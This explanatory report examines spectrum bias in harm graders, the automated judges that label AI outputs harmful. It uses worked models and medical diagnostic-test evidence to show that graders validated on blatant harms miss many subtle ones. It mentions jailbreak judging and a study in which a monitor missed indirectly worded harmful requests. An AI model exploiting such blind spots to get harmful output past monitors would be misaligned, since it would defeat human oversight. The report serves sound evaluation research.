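# Spectrum bias in harm graders: why sensitivity measured on blatant harms overstates sensitivity on subtle ones

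## What is spectrum bias, and why does it concern harm graders?

Spectrum bias is the error of assuming that a test's accuracy on one mix of cases holds on a different mix. Medical researchers first described it in diagnostic tests that did well in early studies but worse in practice. It can arise whenever people check an imperfect detector on one set of cases and use it on another. One such detector is a harm grader, a classifier or prompted language model that labels an AI system's output harmful or not harmful.

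Suppose a developer tests a grader on 1,000 outputs that experts have judged harmful. The grader flags 950 of them, so the developer reports that it catches 95% of harms. The harm was plain on the surface in 950 of the 1,000 outputs, and the grader flagged 931 of those (98%). In the other 50, a reader had to infer the harm from context or from knowledge of the subject, and the grader flagged 19 (38%). The developer then runs the same grader on a newer AI system, whose 1,000 harmful outputs include 200 plain ones and 800 that require inference. At the same two rates, the grader flags 196 and 304, so it now catches only 50% of harms. These figures are hypothetical, but gaps of that size do occur. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a classifier of users' requests flagged 94% of a set of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 15%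 of the same requests when they were worded indirectly.

### What a harm grader does

A harm grader usually reads a user's request together with the AI system's answer and returns a short verdict. In a typical example, *SafeStart* (2026) studied how the safety of certain language models changes when operators run fewer of their internal sub-networks, using Meta's open safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, as the grader. The grader received the original request and the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of the answer, and *SafeStart* counted the answer as unsafe if the grader's output began with "unsafe". The study collected 213,816 such verdicts, far more than most research teams could pay people to produce.

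Researchers use these verdicts to count failures and compare systems. A failure is an output that is harmful according to whatever judgement the researchers treat as the truth. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out that almost every paper on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model answer what it should refuse) reports an attack success rate, and that the judge deciding which answers count as successes is almost always automated. If the judge misses real harm, the reported rate is too low. Outside research, graders also serve as live guardrails, where a missed harm reaches a user. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside benchmarks and automated red-teaming (the machine-run search for inputs that make a model misbehave).

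A request monitor, unlike a harm grader, labels the user's request, before or apart from any answer. The same software can fill both roles. Llama Guard 3, for example, graded answers in *SafeStart* but was given only requests in Karne's experiment. Results about request monitors apply to harm graders by analogy, and the analogy needs checking each time.

To measure how good a grader is, researchers compare its verdicts on a validation set of outputs with a trusted judgement of each output, called the reference standard. The reference standard may be an expert's label, a vote among annotators or, where a program can verify the harm, an executed test. The target set consists of the outputs whose failure rate someone later wants to know.

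Researchers usually pay little attention to whether a grader's results on a validation set carry over to the target set. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) call language-model judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, and add that researchers rarely check them beyond their agreement with people on simple, static benchmarks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four published judges on answers that several jailbreak methods had drawn from four models. Earlier work had reported high agreement between such judges and human raters, but against 6,642 new human labels, the judges' accuracy was on average only slightly better than chance.

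That result is a reason for caution about transfer in general, but it doesn't show a drop in the share of harms caught, because accuracy reflects both missed harms and false alarms. People also labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the data exclude any harm that judge missed.

### Counting a grader's errors

Separating missed harms from false alarms takes a table with two rows and two columns. Gao tested a dedicated classifier on 596 answers from the validation set of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, with the majority vote of three human annotators as the reference standard. The rates in the paper work out to these counts:

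| | Harmful by the reference standard | Harmless by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the answer | 263 | 52 |
| Grader leaves it unflagged | 7 | 274 |
| Total | 270 | 326 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of true failures that the grader flags, here 263 of 270, or 97.4%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the grader does not flag, here 274 of 326, or 84.0%. The Youden index is the sum of the two minus one, which is zero for a grader no better than chance and 0.81 for this one.

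Sensitivity uses only the left-hand column, so the 97.4% would not have changed if Gao had added ten thousand harmless answers to the set. But it depends on which failures the set contains, so it is not a fixed property of the grader. Another 270 failures might have been harder to catch. Case mix means the proportions of easy and hard cases among the true failures, and likewise among the harmless outputs. For failures, the most important distinction is between blatant ones, whose harm is plain on the surface, and subtle ones, whose harm a reader must infer from context, implication or expertise, though in practice there is no sharp line between them.

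In this table and throughout the report, a "positive" is a harmful output. Several papers on language-model judges use the opposite convention. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a positive as a correct response, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect responses that the judge catches.

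Confusing the two conventions can reverse the meaning of a result. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on the web. Three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the attempts and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. A positive here is a successful attempt, so the low sensitivities mean that the judges failed to recognise many successes. They don't measure how many failures the judges missed. The figures do show that a judge's error rate can depend heavily on the kind of case it grades, though Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not be the cause.

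Uneven error rates are a particular problem when comparing groups, and epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* applies the term when, for instance, the chance of a wrong disease label differs between people exposed to a substance and people not exposed. Such errors can exaggerate a real difference between the groups, hide it or create a false one. For a harm grader, the groups may be two AI systems. In the example at the start, both systems produced 1,000 harmful outputs, but the grader counted 950 for the older system and 500 for the newer one. From those counts, a reader would wrongly conclude that the newer system was almost twice as safe.

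Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found the same problem in an automatic scorer that marked unsupported claims in six models' answers to questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Follow-up prompts either asked the models neutrally to reconsider or pressed them in various ways. Across all prompts, the scorer did well, with an F1 score (a single figure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right) of 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With 48 responses per prompt, that spread could be due to chance, and a formal test did not rule this out.

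A larger comparison on matched cases provides firmer evidence. The scorer measured a 9.3-percentage-point rise in unsupported claims when the prompt expressed certainty rather than being neutral, while the reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points. Another language model produced the reference labels, so the gap measures disagreement with a second judge that may also be wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

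Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, traces the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to a 1947 paper by the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after being introduced into medical practice with optimism. They reviewed a series of studies and found two recurring faults. Some studies included too narrow a range of people with the disease, people without it, or both, which could make a test look better than it was. In others, the people who interpreted the test and the people who established the true diagnosis had not worked independently, which could have the same effect.

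One of their two examples was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Later studies show how much a test's sensitivity depends on which patients researchers test. *A novel multiplex-protein array for serum diagnostics of colon cancer* combined the antigen with a second blood marker and detected 93% of the most advanced colon cancers but 21% of the earliest, in groups of only 15 and 19 patients. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection of colorectal cancer* used blood samples taken before diagnosis. At the usual threshold, the antigen test alone had a sensitivity of 25% in the year before diagnosis. A screening test would be most useful for early detection, but a study of patients with advanced cancer would have given little indication that sensitivity was so low at that stage.

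Newman and Kohn (2020), in the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, describe how the choice of study participants can bias a test's measured accuracy. Sensitivity comes out too high if the diseased group consists of the "sickest of the sick", and specificity comes out too high if the comparison group consists of the "wellest of the well". Neither choice affects the other measure. Mild cases lower measured sensitivity, so a badly chosen sample can also make a test look worse than it is. For a harm grader, a validation set full of blatant failures is the equivalent of a diseased group made up of the sickest patients.

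Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because a test's performance naturally varies between groups of patients. They also note that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase "spectrum bias" themselves. It can be useful to keep both terms, using "spectrum effect" for the variation and "spectrum bias" for the mistake of ignoring it.

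Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected hospital patients and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients with symptoms of bacterial infection is infected, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection based on the hospital figures, but a 50% chance based on the population figures.

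### The claim in three parts

A harm grader's sensitivity varies with the kind of failure, and validation sets lean towards blatant failures. Correcting a measured failure rate with a single sensitivity figure therefore still leaves it too low. This conclusion depends on both premises, and either can be false without the other. If a grader missed blatant and subtle failures equally often, the validation set's mix of cases would not affect the grader's measured sensitivity. If the validation set had the same mix of cases as the target set, the measured sensitivity would be right even if the grader missed subtle failures more often.

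Whether sensitivity varies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between graders. Eiras and colleagues found that changing only the style of the outputs in a dataset could add as much as 0.24 to the share of harms a judge missed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models judge explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This finding is suggestive at most, because the study had no reference standard and measured how consistently judges agreed with themselves and with one another.

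Whether validation sets lean towards blatant failures is an empirical question, and a set can lean the other way. Crayton's scorer caught 97% of unsupported claims (120 of 124) in a balanced sample of responses, but 66% (111 of 169) in a sample that Crayton had deliberately loaded with difficult ones. Anyone who applied the 66% figure to ordinary responses would have underestimated the scorer's sensitivity.

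Once the other two questions have answers, the effect on a corrected failure rate can be calculated. The usual method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates the true rate from the flagged rate using one sensitivity and one specificity. In the example at the start, if there were no false alarms, the developer would divide the 500 flagged outputs by 0.95 and report about 526 failures when there were actually 1,000.

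Medical statisticians already know about this problem. *Studies of prevalence*, a review prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, warns that adjusting an infection survey for test performance is not always appropriate, because the people on whom researchers validated the test may differ from the people in the survey. The point is less settled among researchers on language-model judges. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction and describe it as unbiased even when the validation and target sets differ. Ameur and colleagues prove that the correction gives wrong results when a judge's error rates depend on the kind of case and the systems under test produce different kinds, unless the errors happen to cancel. These positions are compatible only if the sets differ in how many failures they contain but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

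## Why does sensitivity change with the mix of cases?

Sensitivity is an average over the failures in a set, so it drops when harder failures replace easy ones, even if the grader, prompt and threshold stay the same. A simple model of how a grader reaches a verdict shows how large the drop can be.

### A model of a single verdict

In the model, every output has a conspicuousness, X, which is how harmful it looks on the features the grader responds to. The grader's score is X plus a random error, and the grader flags the output if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

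Conspicuousness (X) is different from severity. A calm, well-written answer that contains a fatal dosing error may have a lower X than a page of crude insults. The noise term represents the effect on the score of differences in length, format or word choice between equally conspicuous outputs, so it applies even to a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

Suppose the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that the grader flags an output of conspicuousness x at threshold t is then

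P(flag) = Φ(x − t),

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. Let the threshold be 2. A blatant failure with a conspicuousness of 4 escapes only if the noise is below −2, so the grader catches 97.7% of such failures. For a moderate failure at 2.5, the figure is 69.1%. A subtle failure at 1.5 lies below the threshold, and the grader flags it only when the noise happens to add more than 0.5, which occurs 30.9% of the time.

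Differences in conspicuousness matter most near the threshold. Lowering conspicuousness from 5 to 4 reduces the chance of a flag by about 2 percentage points, while lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5 reduces that chance by 38. Measured sensitivity therefore depends mainly on how many of a validation set's failures lie near or below the threshold, and little on whether its blatant failures are extreme or merely obvious.

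The approach comes from medical statistics. Brenner and Gefeller (1997), in *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence*, studied a hypothetical continuous trait that divides people into diseased and healthy. According to *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), they found that sensitivity may depend on how common the disease is about as strongly as the positive predictive value does, which is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease. Doctors have long known that the positive predictive value varies between populations, but many treat sensitivity as a fixed property of the test.

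In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply a model with the same structure to language-model judges. A judge's internal impression of an answer equals the answer's true quality plus noise, and the rating depends on which of several cut-points the impression clears. A yes-or-no criterion has only one cut-point. The noise follows a logistic curve, which they describe as nearly indistinguishable from the normal curve in practice. They fitted the model to seven judges that rated outputs such as summaries, dialogue and edited images. None of these tasks involved harm, so their work supports the form of the conspicuousness model but not the numbers used here.

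### From single verdicts to one sensitivity figure

A set of failures usually contains several kinds. If w is the share of the failures that belong to one kind, and s is the grader's sensitivity on that kind, the overall sensitivity S is the weighted sum

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The s values depend on the grader, and the w values depend on the set. The table applies the formula to the three kinds of failure above, using a validation set of mostly blatant failures and a target set of mostly subtle ones.

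| Kind of failure | Conspicuousness | Sensitivity on this kind | Share of validation failures | Share of target failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 4 | 0.977 | 80% | 10% |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 0.691 | 15% | 30% |
| Subtle | 1.5 | 0.309 | 5% | 60% |
| **All failures** | | | **S = 0.90** | **S = 0.49** |

For the validation set, the sum is 0.80 × 0.977 + 0.15 × 0.691 + 0.05 × 0.309 = 0.90. For the target set, it is 0.10 × 0.977 + 0.30 × 0.691 + 0.60 × 0.309 = 0.49. The same grader at the same threshold misses about 99 of every 1,000 failures in the validation set and 510 of every 1,000 in the target set.

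The developer can't see this from the 0.90 alone. A different grader that caught exactly 90% of each kind of failure would also score 0.90 on the validation set, and would still score 0.90 on the target set. To tell the two graders apart, the developer would have to look at which failures each one missed. For the grader in the table, moderate and subtle failures account for 81 of the 99 misses, though they make up only a fifth of the validation failures.

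The weighted sum is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not the conspicuousness model is right. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with no noise. If 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor, a perfect test for the antibody has a sensitivity of 80% for the disease, because it detects every carrier and no one else. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common among patients whose disease began later, so the same test is more sensitive in those patients, even though each patient's result is certain. A grader that only matched keywords would likewise catch every failure that contained a listed word and miss all the others.

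### Two simulated populations

Real cases vary continuously rather than falling into three distinct kinds. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this kind of variation, using an approach similar to Brenner and Gefeller's. Each simulated person has a true value X, such as a fasting blood glucose level, and has the disease if X is 7 or more. The test estimates X with some error. People whose true value is close to 7 are the most likely to get a wrong result.

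In their first scenario, X follows a single bell curve, and the researchers shifted its mean while keeping the cut-off at 7. When the mean is near 7, about half the population has the disease, and many of the diseased have values well above the cut-off. When the mean is much lower, only the upper tail of the curve reaches 7, and most people in that tail are only just above it, where a small error can produce a negative result. Sensitivity therefore fell as the disease became rarer. Specificity rose, because more of the healthy people were now far below the cut-off. Each measure varied by about 30% over the simulated range.

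In the second scenario, the distribution of X has two humps, one made up mostly of healthy people and the other mostly of diseased people. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a study can produce such a population if it recruits people with the disease from a hospital and people without it from the community. Few participants then have values near the cut-off.

When 20% of people in each population had the disease, the test's sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 95% in the single-hump population, compared with 98% and 99% in the two-hump population. The test therefore missed 15% of cases in the single-hump population and 2% in the two-hump population. Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, can't explain this difference because it was the same in both.

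The family doctor's two estimates of the chance of infection after a positive test, 78% and 50%, came from these two kinds of study. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are infected, the figures from the study with separately recruited groups give 97 correct positives and 27 false alarms, while the general-population figures give 72 of each. The gap between the two estimates may be too large. The general-population figures include a specificity of 92% at a prevalence of 10%, but in the first scenario specificity rises as disease becomes rarer and is already 95% at a prevalence of 20%. With a specificity of 95%, the doctor's second estimate would be about 62%, still well below 78%.

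A team that collects its failures from a list of notorious harmful answers and its harmless outputs from everyday chat would build a two-hump validation set. A harm grader can also do worse on mild cases than the simulated test. In the simulations, the trait that the test measures also defines the disease. If the test and the definition share a cut-off and errors are equally likely in either direction, even the mildest case has at least an even chance of detection. For a harm grader, the reference standard determines which outputs are harmful, and an expert may recognise harm in an output that looks innocuous. Failures can therefore lie well below the grader's threshold, as the subtle ones in the worked example do, and the grader will miss most of them.

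### Easy harmless cases and the cost of a lower threshold

Specificity is also a weighted sum, over the kinds of harmless output. Suppose that a plainly harmless output, such as a recipe, has a conspicuousness of 0, and a borderline one, such as advice on which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, has a conspicuousness of 1. At a threshold of 2, the grader leaves 97.7% of the plain ones and 84.1% of the borderline ones unflagged. If 90% of the harmless outputs in the validation set are plain, the grader's specificity on that set is 0.96. If only 30% of those in the target set are plain, its specificity on the target set is 0.88.

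Medical tests also have borderline cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that few markers are specific to one disease, so conditions similar to the one a doctor is looking for produce false positives. B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure, can also be high in people with kidney failure. A study that compared heart failure patients only with healthy volunteers would miss those false positives.

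The easy harmful and harmless cases in the validation set give the grader in the example a Youden index of 0.86, compared with 0.37 on the target set.

An operator who learns that the grader is missing subtle failures might lower the threshold. This does raise sensitivity, but it also makes the grader flag more harmless outputs. To bring sensitivity on the target set back up to 0.90, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 2 to 0.5:

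| Kind of output | Conspicuousness | Flagged at threshold 2 | Flagged at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant failure | 4 | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate failure | 2.5 | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| Subtle failure | 1.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| Borderline harmless | 1 | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| Plainly harmless | 0 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

The grader would then flag almost a third of plainly harmless outputs and more than two thirds of borderline ones. Few operators could run a live guardrail with that many false alarms. A team that only wants to count failures can tolerate false alarms if it knows their rate, but that rate also depends on the mix of cases.

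Making the grader more consistent can lower its sensitivity to subtle failures. If the standard deviation of the noise fell by half while the threshold stayed at 2, sensitivity would rise from 0.90 to 0.93 on the validation set but fall from 0.49 to 0.45 on the target set. Subtle failures lie below the threshold, so the grader catches them only when noise pushes their scores above it, and the less noisy grader catches them half as often (15.9% of the time). A developer who compared the two graders on the validation set alone would pick the one that has lower sensitivity on the target set.

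Lower noise helps with subtle failures only if the operator also lowers the threshold. At a threshold of 1, the less noisy grader would catch 84% of subtle failures and flag only 2.3% of plainly harmless outputs, though it would also flag half of the borderline ones. A grader could therefore pass a consistency check and still miss the same subtle failures every time. Choi and colleagues, for example, test whether a judge's ratings hold steady when its prompt contains typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and they treat agreement with people as a separate, later question.

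### When the mix makes no difference

According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity are independent of the population only if the test is perfect or the disease is truly two-valued, and if the chance of error is equal for all individuals. They say these conditions are rarely met. In the weighted sum, the corresponding condition for sensitivity is that all the s values are equal, because any set of shares then gives the same total.

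Sensitivity can change with the mix of cases even when a condition is either present or absent. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical pregnancy test, which would appear to perform better among women at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the very early stages of pregnancy. For a harm grader, equal error rates across cases are most plausible when a simple program could detect the harm, for example by searching an answer for the exact text of a particular password. They are much less plausible for a category like dangerous medical advice, where some mistakes are obvious and others take a specialist to notice.

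Prevalence can change without changing sensitivity, as long as the mix of blatant and subtle failures stays the same. For example, if an AI system produces ten times as many failures in the same proportions, prevalence rises but the grader's sensitivity stays the same.

Machine-learning researchers have argued over this distinction in relation to ROC graphs, which plot a classifier's sensitivity against its false alarm rate. Many researchers expected these graphs to remain valid when one class became more common. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on this if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the criticism overstated. They argued that more people fall ill in an epidemic,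 but the symptoms keep the same proportions to one another unless the organism mutates, so a classifier that works from symptoms keeps its error rates. They accepted that error rates may change in other domains, such as mobile phone fraud, if there are several groups of fraudsters who behave differently and one group grows faster than the rest.

Harmful outputs are more like phone fraud than an epidemic, because the category includes threats, bad financial advice, insecure code and much else, and there is little reason to expect all of these to rise and fall together. This matters for Lee and colleagues' case for correcting a judge's results with a single pair of error rates. They assume that the rates are the same for the labelled set and the test set because it is common practice to use one judge and one prompt on both. That practice keeps the s values the same, but the w values come from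 the data. In their simulation of a shift between the two sets, the share of correct responses in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75% while the judge's error rates were fixed by design, so prevalence changed but case mix did not. Lee and colleagues do recognise that other factors, such as response length, may influence a judge, and they discuss a weaker assumption under which error rates need to match only among responses alike in those factors.

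In practice, prevalence and case mix often change together. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 failures with the validation mix in the worked example, and further safety training removes 95% of the blatant failures, half of the moderate ones and none of the subtle ones. That leaves 40 blatant, 75 moderate and 50 subtle failures. The number of failures falls by more than four fifths, and the grader's sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.64. If the training had removed the same proportion of each kind, sensitivity would still be 0.90.

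Medical studies show the same tendency. Across 6,909 studies of test accuracy, Murad and colleagues found that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, as Brenner and Gefeller had expected. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence may partly stand in for the severity of disease, though imperfect reference standards could also contribute. A large difference in failure rate between a validation set and a target set is therefore a reason to suspect that their case mixes differ too. Similar failure rates are weaker evidence that the mixes match, since the two simulated populations with 20% prevalence had very different sensitivities.

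## How large is the effect in medical testing?

Medical researchers have found that a test's sensitivity can be anywhere from about 20 to more than 80 percentage points higher on easy cases than on hard ones. The gap depends on the test and on how sharply the researchers separate easy and hard cases. The strongest evidence comes from studies that gave one test to one group of patients, since comparisons between studies also reflect differences in equipment, staff and reference standards.

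### One test, one group of patients

In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), Lachs and colleagues studied the urine dipstick, a strip that reacts to signs of a urinary tract infection. Their 366 patients were consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic, so nobody had picked out clear-cut cases. Before the test, each patient's clinician recorded the symptoms and estimated the chance of an infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then read the dipstick and cultured the urine for bacteria as the reference standard.

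The dipstick had a sensitivity of 92% among the 107 patients whom clinicians thought more likely than not to have an infection, and 56% among the other 259. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) for the first figure is 82% to 98%. The published abstract gives 3% to 79% for the second, but the 3% is probably a misprint, because an interval around 56% that reaches 79% would normally start a little above 30%. The 56% is still imprecise and probably rests on only about 20 infected patients. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

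Given this 36-point gap, the dipstick's overall sensitivity would be 88% if nine in ten infected patients belonged to the first group, and 67% if only three in ten did. Lachs and colleagues suggest that such differences in patient mix may explain why earlier studies of the dipstick disagreed.

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reanalysed a French study of the cervical smear test in 1,781 women. All the women also had a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Doctors had referred 461 of the women because of an earlier abnormal smear, and the other 1,320 had come for routine screening. The smear test's sensitivity was 93% in the referred women and 70% in the screened women. Since 285 of the 355 women with disease were in the referred group, the overall sensitivity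 was about 88%. A screening programme that relied on this overall figure would overestimate the test's sensitivity by about 18 percentage points.

Part of the gap arose because the pathologists who did the routine reading had access to each woman's clinical history. Two other pathologists then read the slides without the history and settled their disagreements by consensus or with an independent expert's help. On this second reading, sensitivity was 89% in the referred women and 75% in the screened women, so the gap shrank from 23 points to 14. The second reading was also more thorough, so the missing history may not account for the whole change. A harm grader that reads the request as well as the answer could get similar help from context when the request is plainly malicious.

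### Sensitivity and the strength of the signal

A clinician's estimate is an indirect measure of how easy an infection is to detect, but for COVID-19, researchers could measure the amount of virus itself. Rapid antigen tests detect viral proteins in a swab. The usual reference standard is a laboratory PCR test, which copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The number of copying cycles needed is called the cycle threshold, and a low threshold means the sample contained a lot of virus.

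Dinnes, Sharma and colleagues (2022) pooled many studies in a Cochrane systematic review, *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection*. The tests' average sensitivity was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 69.3% to 76.4%) in people with symptoms and 54.7% (47.7% to 61.6%) in people without. Among people with symptoms, it was 80.9% (76.9% to 84.4%) in the first week of illness and 53.8% (48.0% to 59.6%) in the second. Each estimate is fairly precise because it rests on more than a thousand infections.

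Specificity hardly changed, averaging 99.1% in people with symptoms and 99.7% in people without. Someone who monitored only false positives would not have noticed that the tests missed more infections in one group than in the other.

The averages combine many brands of test, and the people with and without symptoms often came from different studies. *Head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of saliva and nasal rapid antigen SARS-CoV-2 self-testing* avoids this problem by comparing people who all used the same kind of nasal self-test. The test detected 117 of 149 infections in people with symptoms (78.5%) and 7 of 31 in people without (22.6%, with an interval of 9.6% to 41.1%). People without symptoms had less virus on average, but this may not fully explain the gap. Among infections above a set viral load, sensitivity was still 90.4% with symptoms and 38.9% without, though the second figure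 is very imprecise because it comes from 18 people.

Sensitivity differs more when infections are sorted by viral load than when they are sorted by symptoms. According to *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing*, average sensitivity in an earlier version of the Cochrane review was 94.5% (91.0% to 96.7%) for cycle thresholds below 25 and 40.7% (31.8% to 50.3%) for those above 25.

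The 2025 update of the review, by Dinnes, Berhane and colleagues, covers only people without symptoms. It also lists results by viral load for individual studies. The table shows three of these studies, each of a different brand of test.

| Test | High viral load (threshold below 25) | Medium (25 to 30) | Low (above 30) | All infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareStart | 64 of 67 (96%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 6 of 58 (10%) | 83 of 165 (50%) |
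| Panbio | 47 of 47 (100%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 22 of 45 (49%) | 93 of 117 (79%) |
| Innova | 26 of 39 (67%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |

In all three studies, sensitivity falls as viral load falls, but the drop occurs at different viral loads. The Panbio test still detected almost every infection in the medium range, where the CareStart test missed two thirds. This fits the model of a noisy score and a fixed threshold, with a different threshold for each test.

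Case mix doesn't explain every difference in sensitivity between the studies in the table. The CareStart and Panbio studies had almost the same mix of viral loads, with 41% and 40% of infections in the high range and 35% and 38% in the low range. Yet overall sensitivity was 50% in one and 79% in the other. The tests may differ, or the laboratories' cycle thresholds may not be comparable, which Dinnes and colleagues warn about.

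These gaps affected whether rapid antigen tests met the World Health Organization's minimum acceptable sensitivity of 80%. Seven tests reached it on average in people with symptoms in the 2022 review, but none did in people without symptoms in the 2025 update. Average sensitivity was 40.6% (29.7% to 52.6%) in school and university screening and 42.1% (36.9% to 47.5%) in community screening. Of the 146 studies in the update, 104 raised concerns because they tested people without symptoms using a test its maker intended for people with symptoms.

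There is also some evidence about people who judge by visible signs, and a harm grader works more like them than like a chemical test. In the United States, specially trained police officers examine drivers for drug impairment. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the research that American courts commonly rely on to show that these officers' judgements are accurate. In one laboratory study, researchers gave volunteers known doses of drugs. For every drug tested at a lower and a higher dose, the officers were less accurate at identifying people on the lower dose. The study's most prominent accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. Kane does not report sensitivity at each dose, so the direction of this effect is clearer than its size.

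The other two studies took place in the field and included only drivers whom police had already arrested. In one, officers screened the drivers a second time and kept only those whose impairment was apparent on a brief examination. The study reported that when officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, blood tests found such drugs 94% of the time. That figure is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many impaired drivers the officers missed. The study also counted an officer as correct if the blood test found a different type of drug from the one the officer had named.

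### Comparisons across many studies

Researchers who compare test accuracy across many studies often use the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive, divided by the odds that a person without it does. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the odds of a positive result are 4 to 1 in people with the disease and 1 to 4 in people without it, so the ratio is 16.

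Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe two large comparisons. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs, which recruit people with the disease separately from people without it, overstated performance threefold compared with designs that recruit a single group of patients. Rutjes and colleagues (2006) analysed 31 sets of pooled studies and found that performance was overstated by 50% when researchers did not enrol consecutive patients.

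A threefold exaggeration of the odds ratio means a smaller exaggeration of sensitivity. For the test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it would raise the odds ratio from 16 to 48. If both measures rose equally, each would appear to be about 87%. If only sensitivity rose, it would appear to be about 92%. The odds ratio is 48 either way, so it gives only a rough idea of how many cases a test would miss in practice.

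Pavlou and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, which found accuracy 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without. On the same scale, a factor of 14 would raise 80% to about 94% on both measures. In another of their examples, emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg had a sensitivity of 70% in a study that enrolled consecutive patients and 100% in other studies that did not. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the other studies may have left out complex or ambiguous cases, but different doctors carried out the scans, so differences in skill could also have contributed.

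A study can select people with and without a disease separately and still estimate a test's accuracy well, if both groups come from the population in which doctors would use the test. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, repeatedly drew samples from 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. Each sample had between one and four patients without a clot for every patient with one. The accuracy estimates from these samples were very similar to those from the full group.

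Comparisons based on prevalence, like Murad and colleagues' analysis, are weaker evidence of the effect's size because prevalence only roughly indicates case mix.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Some researchers have looked for spectrum bias and found little sign of it. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of Xpert, an automated test for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Sensitivity was 77% (interval 66% to 86%). Ye and colleagues then dropped four studies that had recruited separate control groups. Sensitivity in the remaining five was 80% (59% to 92%), and specificity went from 100% to 99%. They concluded that the four studies had not materially changed the results.

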